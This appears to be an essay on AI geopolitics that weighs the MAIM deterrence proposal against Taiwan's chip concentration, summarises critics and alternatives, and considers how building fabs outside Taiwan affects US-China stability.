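Taiwan's fabs are a poor target for the threats that the MAIM proposal relies on, because a state could not use them to punish one reckless project while sparing hospitals, banks and phone makers. Losing the fabs would also hurt the two sides unequally, so the threat favours China, whereas nuclear deterrence depends on both sides being vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making advanced chips in the United States to avoid the risk in Taiwan. They also want data centres to stay vulnerable, because a project that nobody could disrupt would tempt its owner to race ahead.

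Concentrated chip production may help more with inspection than with threats, because counting chips at a few plants would indicate how large a rival's projects could be. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) needs reliable knowledge of a rival's progress, which is much harder to obtain than chip counts. Chip counts would not reveal a better algorithm. With poor information, a government could miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

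Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, see some value in deterrence but expect it to slow AI development, not stop it for good. They also warn that if developers learn to protect their projects from sabotage, only a missile threat would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubts that such threats would bring stability.

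Other critics want to replace the threats. Geopolitics of AGI's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. RAND researchers suggest an "AGI Rideout", in which the United States would strengthen its AI industry against disruption and prepare defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Spare chip capacity outside Taiwan would support either proposal, because a country that can absorb a loss has less reason to panic in a crisis.

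### What fabs abroad do to stability

Moving chip production out of Taiwan reduces the damage that a war or blockade would do to the rest of the world. Asia Times reports the standard objection that if the world needs Taiwan less, China has less reason to hold back and the United States has less reason to fight. This objection follows from Addison's theory. Ketagalan Media's *From King Cotton to Managed Diffusion* (2026) calls Taiwan's position a paradox because being indispensable drives other countries to look for alternatives.

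Fabs outside Taiwan affect China and the United States differently, which the objection overlooks. TSMC's Arizona plants would not sell to China during a war, so they don't reduce what China would lose. New Chinese fabs do, but China is building those anyway. American plants also weaken China's motive to attack Taiwan in order to deny chips to the United States. In the same two-year scenario, if plants outside Taiwan could meet half of American demand for accelerators, the United States would end 2028 with about 62 million H100 equivalents instead of 46 million, and its lead would still be about 11 to 1.

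The effect of Arizona chip production on American commitment to Taiwan is hard to judge, and nobody can test it before a crisis. A president who could get chips from Arizona would have less to lose by abandoning Taiwan, but could also hold out longer against a quarantine without pressing Taipei to make concessions to restore the chip supply. Less dependence on Taiwan's chips would matter little if American interest in the island rests mainly on geography, alliances and democracy, as the Taipei Times suggests, but Taiwan is right to worry about losing American support if Washington values it mostly for its fabs.

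The transition years are the most dangerous, because Beijing could see that it is losing its chance to cut off America's chip supply. Powell's model suggests that gradual change is safer than a sudden jump. TSMC's American expansion is gradual for wafers but sudden for finished accelerators, because extra American fabs would provide limited protection until TSMC can also package chips in Arizona. Chip designers could spread the change over several years by qualifying Amkor's and Intel's American packaging lines early.

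Taiwan's N-2 rule, which would keep TSMC's overseas plants two generations behind, slows the transition further. Because the newest accelerators would still come from Taiwan, the rule preserves both an American interest in the island and Beijing's opportunity to cut off the supply.
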